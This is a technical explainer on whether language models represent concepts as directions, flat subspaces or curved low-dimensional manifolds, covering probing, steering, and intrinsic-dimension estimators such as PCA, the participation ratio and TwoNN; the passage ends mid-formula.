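# Whether language models hold task features on low-dimensional linear manifolds, and how to test for them

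## Activations, directions, subspaces and manifolds

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next word is. Along the way, it computes thousands of numbers for each word in the text. The numbers get their meaning from training rather than from an engineer's choice. The field of interpretability studies the insides of neural networks to try to work out what these numbers represent.

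Many researchers suspect that the information a model needs for one task, such as judging whether a statement is true or naming the day three days after Monday, varies along only a few dimensions, even though each activation is a long list of numbers. The possible values would then lie on a line or a flat sheet, or at least on a curve or surface that looks flat up close. The best-known version of this idea is the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 447 new papers that used that name in 2025, up from 11 in 2023. It found that a substantial share of these papers base their tools on the idea without testing it.

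### From text to a point in space

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. A stack of layers then revises the vectors. Each layer has an attention block, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward block, which treats every token separately. Neither block overwrites its input. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the work of one layer as two additions, leaving out a normalisation step:

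x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

Each token has a running vector that collects these additions, called the residual stream. An activation is the value of that vector for one token at one layer. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. A ten-token prompt therefore produces 320 activations, counting one per token after each layer.

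A list of 4,096 numbers fixes a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, just as two numbers fix a point on a map. Treating activations as points lets us measure the distances between them and describe the shape that a group of them forms. That shape can have far fewer dimensions than the space. For example, a train's position takes three coordinates, but if we know the track, the distance along it is enough to locate the train. Similarly, *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) notes that activations need not vary independently along all their coordinates. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), each head in an attention block also operates on a low-dimensional part of the residual stream.

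### Concepts, features and their shapes

A concept is a property or quantity that has a value for each input. Truth has two values, the weekday has seven, and the release date of a song has a continuous range. A feature is what the model represents about an input, as researchers find it in the activations. Many papers use the two words interchangeably, which is often harmless, but a feature can differ from the corresponding concept.

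Researchers usually look for a concept in a model's activations with a linear probe, which multiplies each coordinate of an activation x by a weight and adds a constant to the total, giving w·x + b. They fit w and b on labelled examples so that the output predicts the concept's value. For a yes-or-no concept, *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) uses the common variant, logistic regression, which converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for white against black stones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99% at the fourth layer. The feature turned out to be ownership rather than colour, the concept the researchers had chosen.

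A direction is a line through activation space, and a feature may be readable as a single number along it. A few directions span a subspace, which is flat. For example, two directions span a plane. A manifold is a smooth set of points that may curve but looks flat in a small enough neighbourhood, like the surface of the Earth. The tangent space at a point is the subspace that best matches the manifold near that point.

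A curved manifold has an intrinsic dimension, which is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it, and an embedding dimension, which is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains it. For the Earth's surface, these are 2 (latitude and longitude) and 3. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) formalizes a concept as a space Z of values and its manifold as the set of all points φ(z), where φ is a continuous map that sends each value to its own point in activation space. The manifold is a curve if Z is an interval and a loop if Z is a circle. Both have intrinsic dimension 1, but their embedding dimension can be higher.

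One activation has to carry many features at once, and the leading account of how it does so is superposition, the storing of many features as a sum in one vector. In Modell's notation

x = φ₁(z₁) + φ₂(z₂) + … + φₘ(zₘ) + η,

where η gathers up everything else about the input. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes superposition as representing n features in fewer than n dimensions. That is possible because a space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 exactly perpendicular directions but for vastly more that are nearly so. The price is some overlap, so that a probe for one feature picks up faint traces of others. The sum also determines which small moves are possible from a given activation. As *How to track your tangent space* (2026) works out, the tangent space there combines the directions of the one-dimensional features present with the tangent spaces of the curved ones.

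A probe shows only that information is present, so showing that the model uses it requires an intervention. Patching replaces part of one run's activation with the same part from another run. Ablation removes part of an activation, usually by setting it to its mean. Steering changes an activation along a chosen direction or path to change the output.

### Seven days on a circle

The days of the week are small enough to work through by hand. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found them lying in calendar order around a circle inside two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. An idealised version numbers the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6 and puts day d on a circle of radius 1 at

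(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7)).

Monday is at (1, 0) on the unit circle, Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43). The angle alone determines a point's position on the circle, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. The circle fits in a plane but not on a straight line, so the embedding dimension is 2.

The distance between two days k steps apart is 2 sin(πk/7) along the straight line and 2πk/7 along the arc.

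| Steps apart | Straight line | Along the arc | Straight line falls short by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 3% |
| 2 | 1.56 | 1.80 | 13% |
| 3 | 1.95 | 2.69 | 28% |

The choice of distance hardly matters between neighbours, but it matters a good deal between points three steps apart, because the straight line cuts across the interior.

This is what "locally linear" means, and the approximation gets worse with distance from the point where the tangent touches the circle. At Monday, the tangent is the vertical line through (1, 0). Moving along it by a tenth of a day's arc ends 0.004 from the corresponding point on the circle. Moving by a full day's arc ends 0.39 from Tuesday, and moving by three days' arc ends 2.95 from Thursday, which is more than the circle's diameter. For small steps, the error is about half the square of the step, and on a circle ten times as wide the same step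 would give a tenth of the error. A claim of local linearity is therefore of little use without the distance over which it is supposed to hold.

Weekday representations in real models deviate from a flat, evenly spaced circle. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) applied principal component analysis (PCA), which orders perpendicular directions by how much the data vary along them, to Mistral's representations of days and months. Both sets form rings in the first two components, but the third shows that the rings bend out of the plane. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) measured gaps of 44 to 60 degrees between adjacent days in Llama-3.1-8B, where even spacing would give about 51.

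### Three meanings of "linear"

Whether the weekday circle is linear depends on which of several properties "linear" refers to, and researchers do not always specify which one they mean.

They may mean that a linear function can read the concept's value from the activation. On the circle, a linear probe recovers the cosine and sine of the angle exactly. It can also tell Monday from the other six days, since a straight line separates Monday's point from the rest. But it can't accurately recover the day's number, from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday. The best linear fit explains only 66% of the variance and puts Monday at 2.0 and Tuesday at 0.75, in the wrong order.

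They may instead mean that the points lie in a flat subspace of low dimension. The circle meets this definition because it lies in a plane. The definition is easy to meet when a concept has few values, though, because any seven points fit in a flat space of six dimensions. Finding that the seven weekdays fit in two dimensions is therefore informative, but finding that they fit in six would not be.

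Or they may mean, more strictly, that the feature occupies a single direction. The circle does not meet this definition, even though its intrinsic dimension is 1. Engels and colleagues added a footnote on this distinction after an earlier version of their paper set off a discussion. Their circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace, but not in the stricter sense, because that subspace has more than one dimension.

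In real models, a linear probe can also read a quantity that isn't stored along a line. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters since the last line break. A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. Yet the average activations for each count from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and it took six principal components to capture 95% of their variance. A linear probe can read the count from such a curve if position along one direction increases steadily with the count, as height does along a spiral staircase.

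As a working hypothesis, Modell and colleagues suggest that training produces the twists because later layers rely heavily on linear operations. If a quantity z runs from 0 to 1 along a simple arc, a linear function can recover z. To let a linear function also recover any polynomial in z up to degree p, their construction winds the curve through p + 2 dimensions. The extra bends make more functions of z available to the next layer.

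"Linear" also has a sense closer to the mathematical one. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah acknowledged that his team's earlier definition conflated two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly. By linearly, he means that features combine by addition and that a stronger feature is a scaled-up version of a weaker one. A circle can satisfy both addition and scaling if its angle represents the day of the week and its radius represents the strength, and Engels and colleagues found an intensity direction that makes their circles more like cones. Olah thinks linearity matters much more than one-dimensionality, because most methods would need little change to handle multi-dimensional features, whereas the field would have to start over if addition and scaling failed.

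Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, warn against treating a probe's weights and a steering vector as the same thing, although both are lists of 4,096 numbers in a model of that size. Suppose one coordinate of every activation becomes ten times larger, as if someone had changed its units. To keep the same effect, the matching entry of the steering vector must grow tenfold, while the probe's matching weight must shrink to a tenth. Without a further assumption about how to measure angles and lengths, the direction used to read a concept does not determine the direction that changes it.

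### Wrong readings and wrong edits

People who probe a model for signs of falsehood, or steer it away from some behaviour, assume a geometry whether or not they state it. The weekday circle shows how that assumption can fail. An edit that moves an activation in a straight line from Monday to Thursday passes, at its midpoint, only 0.22 from the centre of the circle, far from any weekday.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) made edits of this kind in Llama 3.1 8B. Straight-line steering made probability jump between days that are not adjacent, while steering along a curve fitted through the days moved it through the intervening days in order. For weekdays, distances between activations along the curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances between the model's natural outputs, compared with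 0.89 for straight-line distances. For people's ages, the correlations were 0.999 and 0.36, so the error from assuming flatness varies a great deal between concepts. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports a related pattern on artificial surfaces, where the advantage of a curved method over straight-line steering grew with the curvature.

It is also possible to assume more of a curve than the data support, because a smooth line through the seven weekday averages only interpolates between them. Gupta and colleagues tested whether positions between two days encode the time of day, and they seem not to. Steering up to halfway towards the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Steering the same distance off the ring, along the difference between early and late times, changed it by one to two hours. Steering around the ring at an early layer produced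 steps, with little change near each day and rapid change in between. The smooth transitions that Wurgaft and colleagues saw came from steering close to the output. Gupta and colleagues interpret the ring as seven separate states arranged in a circle. They add that weekdays are already a discrete concept, and that a concept such as colour might behave differently.

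## The competing hypotheses and what each predicts

The weekday ring fits several accounts of what a model stores. Its seven points could be combinations of ordinary one-dimensional features, positions in a plane, or positions on a continuous loop. Or the loop may be real, but the model uses little of it when it computes. Researchers have written each account as a formula, where h is the activation.

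### Single directions

h = Σⱼ aⱼcⱼ

Each cⱼ is a fixed direction for one feature, and aⱼ is that feature's strength. The sum is sparse, meaning almost all the aⱼ are zero for any one input. Engels and colleagues attribute this version to Elhage and colleagues' 2022 work on superposition. It is also the assumption behind sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that learn a large dictionary of directions and rebuild each activation from a few of them.

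The best support for this hypothesis is that researchers have used simple tools to find directions for the truth of a statement, the state of an Othello board and the longitude of a place, and that adding a vector along such a direction often changes the output as expected. But the hypothesis can fit almost any result if researchers may add directions freely. For example, a dictionary with one direction per weekday reproduces the seven points of the weekday ring exactly, but their circular order is then just a coincidence of how the directions are arranged. Lewis Smith, replying to comments on his essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), accepted that a mechanism that is hard to express in terms of such directions would count against the hypothesis. He added that a vaguer definition of "feature" could rescue it, and that people often defend it this way.

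### Flat subspaces

h = Σᵢ Vᵢfᵢ

Here fᵢ is a short list of numbers, and the matrix Vᵢ maps that list into a flat subspace. For the weekdays, fᵢ is the pair (cosine, sine) and Vᵢ has two columns. Engels and colleagues proposed this version and required that no feature split into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Without this condition, any two-dimensional feature could also be treated as a sum of two one-dimensional ones. On the weekday ring, a cosine of 0.62 allows only two sines, 0.78 for Tuesday and −0.78 for Sunday, so the coordinates are not independent.

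Chris Olah, writing for Anthropic, describes a multidimensional feature as a continuous family of one-dimensional features, with a ray for each point and no ray more basic than the others. Probing for a single property, such as "Monday", picks out one of these rays, so it finds a direction even though the feature is multidimensional. Much of the evidence for single directions therefore supports flat subspaces equally well.

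### Curved manifolds

h = Σᵢ fᵢ(mᵢ), summed over the few concepts present in the input

This is the superposition sum given earlier, with fᵢ(mᵢ) as the point that concept i contributes from its manifold. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) call it an additive mixture of manifolds in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* If every manifold is a ray, each term is a multiple of one fixed direction and the formula reduces to Σ aⱼcⱼ. Each manifold also lies inside some flat subspace, so the formula is compatible with the flat-subspace hypothesis too. The manifold hypothesis adds that activations occupy only a thin part of that subspace. For weekdays, they should lie near the circle and leave its interior empty.

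Bhalla and colleagues use the formula as a working model, without claiming that real networks satisfy it. In a footnote, they describe the word "manifold" as partly convention and partly hope. Still, they found smooth curved arrangements for ages, temperatures and days in Llama 3.1 8B, and a bowl-shaped surface for colours, with hue changing around the bowl.

The steering experiments of Wurgaft and colleagues are the strongest evidence for this hypothesis. In one, which reversed the procedure of those described earlier, they searched for activations that would make the model's outputs pass through a natural sequence. The resulting path followed the curvature of the fitted manifold. This result is harder to dismiss as a product of the curve-fitting, because the search targeted outputs rather than the fitted curve.

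The pattern does not hold for every ordered concept. Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, tested bracket depth, indentation, table position and numeric magnitude in three models. They found one-dimensional curves where the model could work out the value from the token itself. Tasks that required the model to combine information across positions or extract meaning produced higher-dimensional or incoherent structure.

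### Curved geometry, linear use

h(z) = a(z)p + r(z)

This formula splits the representation of a value z into its position a(z) along one direction p and a remainder r(z) that is perpendicular to p and contains the curvature. The hypothesis is that the statistics of the training data produce the curve, while a given operation depends on a(z) and hardly at all on r(z). *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) provides the main support, finding that Qwen2.5-7B compares numbers along single directions although its number representations curve.

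A follow-up by Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026), *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, explains why a model might need both parts. In a small attention model that must find the largest number so far and then name it, attention compares vectors by their inner products. The arrangement with the smallest total squared length puts the numbers on a single ray, with larger numbers further out. But a linear readout without a constant term also scores each candidate answer by an inner product, so moving outward along the ray multiplies all the scores by the same factor. The same candidate scores highest everywhere on the ray, so the model could select the largest number but not name it.

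Something off the ray has to carry the number's identity. A straight line that misses the origin would be enough, so the representation need not be curved. The argument still undermines the strongest form of the hypothesis, which treats everything except the line as a useless by-product, because the remainder may be essential for reading out the number even if it plays no part in comparison.

### Why curves should arise

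Modell and colleagues derive the geometry of a manifold from two assumptions about the feature's part of each activation, scaled to length 1. The first is that the continuous map described earlier gives each concept value its own point. The second is that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity between these scaled vectors depends only on the distance d between the values and equals g(d²), where g falls as d grows.

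For two vectors u and v of length 1, |u − v|² = 2 − 2cos. Since g(0) = 1, a small distance gives g(d²) ≈ 1 + g′(0)d², and therefore

|u − v| ≈ √(−2g′(0)) · d.

The length of each short step along the manifold is proportional to the length of the matching step in the concept. The same proportion holds for whole paths, so the shortest paths along the manifold correspond to the shortest paths in the concept. Cosine similarity between distant points may be a poor guide to how far apart their values are, but adding up short steps along the manifold still recovers the distance.

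Modell and colleagues tested this on the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small. The years lay along a curve in nearly perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but the distances along it were not proportional to the number of years between them. When they instead measured the gaps between years on the scale log(2019 − year), using the year GPT-2 was released, the correlation between these gaps and the distances along the curve rose to 0.99. On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. The fit is impressive, but a scale chosen after the simpler one failed is weaker evidence than one predicted beforehand.

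This argument does not explain where the similarities come from. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces them to how often words appear near each other. It starts with word embedding models, which are simple models that give each word one vector regardless of context. These models learn the leading eigenvectors of a matrix M, whose entry for words i and j is roughly log(Pᵢⱼ/(PᵢPⱼ)), the logarithm of the ratio between how often the two words occur together and how often they would by chance.

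Suppose that the entry for two months depends only on the interval between them, so that April and June are as closely associated as September and November. Each row of the months' part of M is then a shifted copy of the row above, and the eigenvectors of such a matrix are sine and cosine waves. With x running from −1 to 1 over the year, the vector for a month is proportional to

(a₁cos πx, a₁sin πx, a₂cos 2πx, a₂sin 2πx, …).

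If the association decays exponentially with distance, on a scale σ, and there are many values, then aₙ = √(2σ/(1 + σ²π²n²)). The amplitudes shrink as the frequency of the waves increases. The first pair of waves forms the circle, and the later pairs bend it out of its plane. Historical years do not wrap around, so the same reasoning predicts an open, rippled curve for them.

The circle is also surprisingly robust. Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between months from the statistics of English Wikipedia, and embeddings of 1,000 dimensions still arranged the months in a circle. Many other words follow the seasons ("ski" appears near "December" more often than near "August"), and their co-occurrences with the months are enough to restore the order. The proofs cover only word embeddings, but the predicted shapes also match those inside large language models.

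This result gives some support to both sides of the dispute over whether models use these curves. It explains why curves are so common, but it also shows that they can appear in models that do no computation with them. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports something similar for numbers, which some language models place on a helix. Even classical word embeddings learn number features that repeat with periods 2, 5 and 10, but only some models arrange these features so that a linear classifier can sort numbers by their remainder after division by the period. Finding a periodic curve is therefore not enough to show that a model can do arithmetic with it.

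### Why straight directions should arise

The case for linear structure starts from the architecture. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) points out that attention copies information between tokens by matrix multiplication, and that another matrix multiplication produces the final score for each possible next token. If one of these steps reads a feature from an activation h as w·h, then activations that give the same reading can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. All the information this step reads therefore lies along w, whatever the context.

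The argument assumes much of its conclusion, since it covers only information that a linear step reads. It does not exclude curves, because several steps can read the same concept along different directions. Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 with a nonlinear network in place of the usual linear output. The model reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. In the runs where the probe did succeed, the embeddings had formed a circle, so linear readability occurred together with a curved shape.

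A separate worry is whether single directions leave enough room for everything a model knows. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish storing features as Σ aⱼcⱼ from being able to recover each aⱼ with a linear probe. Let m be the number of features, k the largest number active at once and d the number of dimensions. Up to constant factors:

- With any method of decoding, d = k log(m/k) is enough.
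- With linear probes, d = k² log m is enough, and at least (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary.

A short proof that k² log m dimensions are enough uses random unit vectors whose inner products with one another all stay below a small number μ. A probe for one feature picks up at most μ from each of the other active features, so its total error is below kμ. Setting μ = ε/k keeps the error under ε, and random vectors achieve this once d exceeds roughly 4 ln(m)/μ², which equals 4k² ln(m)/ε².

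The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with d, so in principle there is enough room for them. But the guaranteed number falls sharply as more features are active at once. With 4,096 dimensions and ε = 0.5, this construction guarantees room for about 28,000 features if five are active at once, but only about a dozen if ten are. These figures assume the worst case, in which all the interference adds up. On a typical input, much of it would cancel.

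Because of the gap between the two bounds, a failed linear probe does not prove that a model stores features on curved manifolds. The model could store them along straight directions, but so densely that recovering them all requires a nonlinear decoder.

### What to fix before looking

Any finite set of points lies on some smooth curve. For example, a curve can pass exactly through the seven weekday averages in calendar order, alphabetical order or any other order. A flat subspace can also fit any finite set of points exactly if it has enough dimensions. Each of the four hypotheses is therefore testable only once researchers specify how many dimensions it can use, how much scatter is allowed and which new inputs it must predict.

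The number of dimensions depends heavily on the criterion used to count them. Under Karkada and colleagues' formula for a cyclic concept with many evenly spaced values, the plane of the circle holds at most about 61% of the variance, and reaching 95% takes at least 24 dimensions. Yet the loop's intrinsic dimension is 1, and it looks two-dimensional in a plot.

Scatter makes the shape of a representation harder to determine. If the days of the week lie on a circle of radius 1, scatter of 0.1 hides the difference between the circle and its tangent for about half a day's arc on either side, unless the researcher averages over many inputs. The range of values matters too, because a short stretch of a curve is nearly straight. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) reconciles two apparently opposite findings about numbers on the grounds that their representations follow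 a logarithmic curve overall, but the curve is straight enough locally for linear probes to work.

The best protection against an over-flexible fit is to test it on new inputs. A researcher can fit the curve on some values and predict where the others will fall, or fit it on one wording and test it on another. Karkada and colleagues showed overfitting in a linear probe for years by giving it more and more principal components. Its training error vanished once there were as many components as training examples, and its error on held-out years peaked at the same point. Strict criteria can also remove most candidates. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) found that only 46 of 1,330 cases in arithmetic passed separate tests of decodability, shape, ownership and causal use.

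With these limits, the hypotheses predict different experimental results. Steering best distinguishes flat subspaces from curved manifolds, since both hypotheses predict that ablating the whole subspace will remove the concept. Ablation is also less decisive because, as Hindupur and colleagues caution, a model that loses a component it normally uses may reach the same answer in another way.

| Hypothesis | Probe dimension | Shape | Straight-line steering | Ablation |
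|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single directions | One direction is enough for each feature | Points along a ray, ordered by strength | Output changes steadily over the whole range | Removing one direction removes the feature |
| Flat subspaces | A few directions, with no gain from more | Points may fill the subspace | Output stays sensible anywhere between natural points | Removing one direction leaves part of the concept; removing the subspace removes it |
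| Curved manifolds | Accuracy can keep rising up to the embedding dimension, although the intrinsic dimension is low | A thin curve or surface with empty space around it | Works for short steps; long steps leave the manifold and outputs jump or degrade | Removing one direction confuses values that differ mainly along it; removing the subspace removes the concept |
| Curved geometry, linear use | One direction for the operation under study, more for others | Curved | Works along that direction for that operation, even off the curve | Removing the direction harms that operation; removing the remainder spares it but may harm others |

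## Collecting activations and measuring how many dimensions they fill

The four hypotheses predict different numbers of dimensions for a feature, so testing them means counting dimensions. The count depends on the model, the prompts, the activations and the formula, and a careless choice of prompts can reverse the result of a comparison.

### From prompts to activations

The first step is to write prompts in which only one concept varies. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses such prompts to test whether harder grammar produces activations of higher dimension. In one comparison, the two versions of a sentence differ only in whether a blacksmith is babbling "and" the politicians are doubting or babbling "that" they are doubting. Every sentence ends in a present participle, so the type of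 final word can't explain a difference. In another comparison, the sentences end in nouns, adverbs or adjectives. Baroni and colleagues did not attribute the general fall in dimension across layers in that comparison to the grammar, because the varied endings could have caused it.

Researchers usually record activations at the last token of each prompt, because only that token can draw on the whole text and the model predicts the next word from it. If the concept belongs to a particular word, the prompt can end at that word. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) cut Wikipedia passages off at the noun they wanted to study. In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) instead averaged the activations over all the tokens of a protein sequence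 or an image. Averaging makes inputs of different lengths comparable, but it obscures information that the model holds at only one position.

Recording every layer takes little extra compute, and it keeps researchers from reporting only the layer with the tidiest result. The measured dimension can also depend on where in each layer the activations are recorded. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) found a clear rise and fall in dimension across layers in the feed-forward blocks' outputs, but smoother changes in the residual stream.

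The next decision is whether to centre the activations by subtracting their mean from each one. Without centring, the distance from zero to the mean counts as variation. But centring removes information needed to test the single-direction hypothesis, which predicts rays starting at zero. *How to track your tangent space* notes that zero is a natural origin for a transformer, because the residual stream is a sum and the normalisation steps measure length from zero. Both versions are therefore worth keeping.

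Rescaling every coordinate to the same variance is a bigger step because it changes which directions have large variance. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) sets a strict standard, treating a component count as a property of the model only if it stays the same when the model is rewritten in different coordinates without changing its outputs. A simpler safeguard is to report the count with and without rescaling.

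Researchers also need to decide whether to keep prompts that the model answers wrongly. If it answers that three days after Thursday is Saturday, its activation may encode Saturday while the label is Sunday. Dropping these prompts removes the mismatch but can also remove most examples of the harder values, so the results should report how many examples remain for each value. Anyone studying failures will want to keep these prompts. The choice can affect the measured dimension, since Joshi and colleagues saw the rise and fall only where a model's accuracy was well above its baseline.

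The last step before looking at the data is to split it. Osman and colleagues drew four samples for each condition, using the same nouns in different passages, and the estimates barely differed between samples. This rules out luck in drawing the passages, but the result could still hold only for those nouns. Testing whether it generalizes requires setting aside whole values or whole wordings before choosing a layer or a number of components.

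### Four measures of dimension

PCA finds perpendicular directions in the activations and gives each an eigenvalue λ, the variance along that direction. Direction i explains a share λᵢ/Σλ of the total variance. With eigenvalues 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1, the shares are 40%, 30%, 10%, 10% and 10%. The "dimension" is the number of directions needed to explain a chosen share of the variance, so here it is two at a 70% threshold and four at 90%.

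The participation ratio avoids the threshold:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

For the same eigenvalues, the participation ratio is 10²/28, or about 3.6. If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, it is exactly D. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that a tiny extra eigenvalue raises the matrix's rank by one but hardly changes the ratio. The ratio is, however, highly sensitive to whether the activations are centred. If the mean activation has a squared length of 100 and is perpendicular to the five directions, leaving it in adds an eigenvalue of 100, and the ratio falls from 3.6 to 1.2.

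The two-nearest-neighbour estimate, or TwoNN, uses only distances between points. Suppose that the points around some activation have constant density on a d-dimensional manifold, and that its nearest and second-nearest neighbours are at distances r₁ and r₂. The nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere within distance r₂. The volume within a given distance grows as the d-th power of that distance, so the chance that r₂/r₁ exceeds a number m is m⁻ᵈ. It follows that ln(r₂/r₁) has an average of 1/d, and for N activations

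d ≈ N / Σ ln(r₂/r₁).

A mean log ratio of 0.2 gives 5 dimensions, and a mean of 0.05 gives 20. At 20 dimensions, the second neighbour is typically only about 5% further away than the first, so the estimate is sensitive to small errors in distance. Two common variants use more distant neighbours. The maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) averages the log ratios over k neighbours, and Gride compares the distances to pairs of neighbours such as the 64th and 128th.

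Local PCA takes the k nearest neighbours of one activation, centres them and counts the directions that explain most of their variance. On the weekday circle, neighbours within half a day's arc on either side have about 99% of their variance along the tangent, so the count is one. The method needs a dense sample. *How to track your tangent space* found it noisy even in a network with a 16-dimensional residual stream, because some neighbours belonged to other parts of the manifold. In high dimensions, the corpus needed for a dense sample becomes prohibitively large.

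PCA and the participation ratio, applied to all the points, estimate the embedding dimension. TwoNN, its variants and local PCA estimate the intrinsic dimension. A circle and a filled disc show the difference:

| Measure | Circle, many random points | Disc, evenly filled | Estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 2 directions, 50% each | 2 directions, 50% each | Embedding dimension |
| Participation ratio | 2 | 2 | Embedding dimension |
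| TwoNN | About 1 | About 2 | Intrinsic dimension |
| Local PCA | 1 | 2 | Intrinsic dimension |

The measures can disagree much more than this. The loop predicted earlier for cyclic concepts has an intrinsic dimension of 1 and a participation ratio of 5, but it takes 24 dimensions to capture 95% of its variance. All three numbers are correct, but a paper that reports only one leaves most of the shape undescribed.

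### What the estimates show across layers

Much of the later work follows *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (Ansuini, Laio and colleagues, 2019), which applied TwoNN to image classifiers. In VGG and ResNet networks, the estimated dimension rose to 100–120 between a fifth and two fifths of the way through. In all the networks tested, it ended between 12 and 25 in the last hidden layer. For VGG-16, TwoNN gave about 18 in that layer, while PCA needed about 200 directions to explain 90% of the variance, which suggested a strongly curved manifold. As a check, Ansuini and colleagues ran TwoNN on random Gaussian points with the same covariance but no such curvature, and the estimate was about a hundred times as high.

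Valeriani and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in transformers. In protein models with 35 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters, the dimension peaked at about 20, 25 and 32, then fell to a long plateau between 5 and 7. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024), Cheng, Doimo and colleagues found a high-dimensional phase in five language models on three datasets. Models that reached this phase in earlier layers were better at predicting text.

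More recent studies of language models found dimensions in the same range. Joshi and colleagues gave 28 open models multiple-choice questions and templated arithmetic, and most estimates fell between 5 and 37, although the activations had between 768 and 4,096 coordinates. On some tasks, accuracy jumped just after the dimension peaked, but they describe this as a correlation, not a cause. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, found peaks of about 19 to 22, or 1–3% of the available dimensions, in six models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. In six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, Baroni and colleagues found that sentences joined by "that" reached a higher dimension than those joined by "and", usually starting around the layers where the dimension for ordinary text peaks.

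In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) argue that these estimates do not track intrinsic dimension, which would mean that the results above are not direct evidence for low-dimensional manifolds. Nearly every component of a neural network is Lipschitz, meaning that it can stretch the distance between two points by at most some fixed factor. Such a function can't spread a line out into a sheet, so the true intrinsic dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next. Yet when Schulte and Rügamer ran 10,000 Wikipedia prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, the estimates rose through the early layers.

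This argument has a gap for the last token of a prompt, because attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The token's activation does not depend only on its own value one layer before, so its dimension could rise. Schulte and Rügamer have a second argument that covers this case. A model with a finite vocabulary can produce only countably many activations, so they have dimension zero at every layer, as any countable set of points does.

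The second argument is correct, but it also shows that the strict definition of dimension doesn't capture what researchers want to know, which is how the cloud of activations looks at distances larger than the gaps between points. At those distances, a tightly folded curve can look like a sheet, and the estimated dimension can rise. An estimate therefore means little unless the scale at which it was made is also given.

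Schulte and Rügamer also examined why the estimates rise. In the early layers, near and distant neighbours move apart by similar amounts, which pushes the ratios between their distances towards 1 and raises the estimates. The estimates also closely track the entropy of the PCA eigenvalues, which measures how evenly the variance spreads over directions. Chun and colleagues note that the logarithm of the participation ratio belongs to the same family of entropies. The familiar hump may therefore reflect embedding dimension more than intrinsic dimension, even though the estimators were designed to measure intrinsic dimension.

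### Errors from sampling

The averages (or centroids) of k values fill at most k − 1 dimensions, so the seven weekday averages always fit in six. A count close to that limit at every layer may simply reflect the number of values. Shuffling the labels and recomputing the centroids gives a baseline. If the real centroids fill about as many dimensions as the shuffled ones, the number of values probably determined the result. TwoNN doesn't help with so few points. On an evenly spaced ring, for example, each day has two nearest neighbours at exactly the same distance, so every log ratio is zero and the estimate is infinite.

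Using individual activations instead of centroids creates another problem. With 1,000 prompts per weekday, the nearest neighbours of a Monday activation will mostly be other Mondays, and TwoNN will measure how the wording varies around Monday rather than the ring of days. Osman and colleagues worked out when this happens. Suppose that N activations come from n different words, with N/n for each word, and that the estimator looks at the k-th neighbour. If k is smaller than N/n, all the neighbours can share the same word. The switch begins at

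n = N/k,

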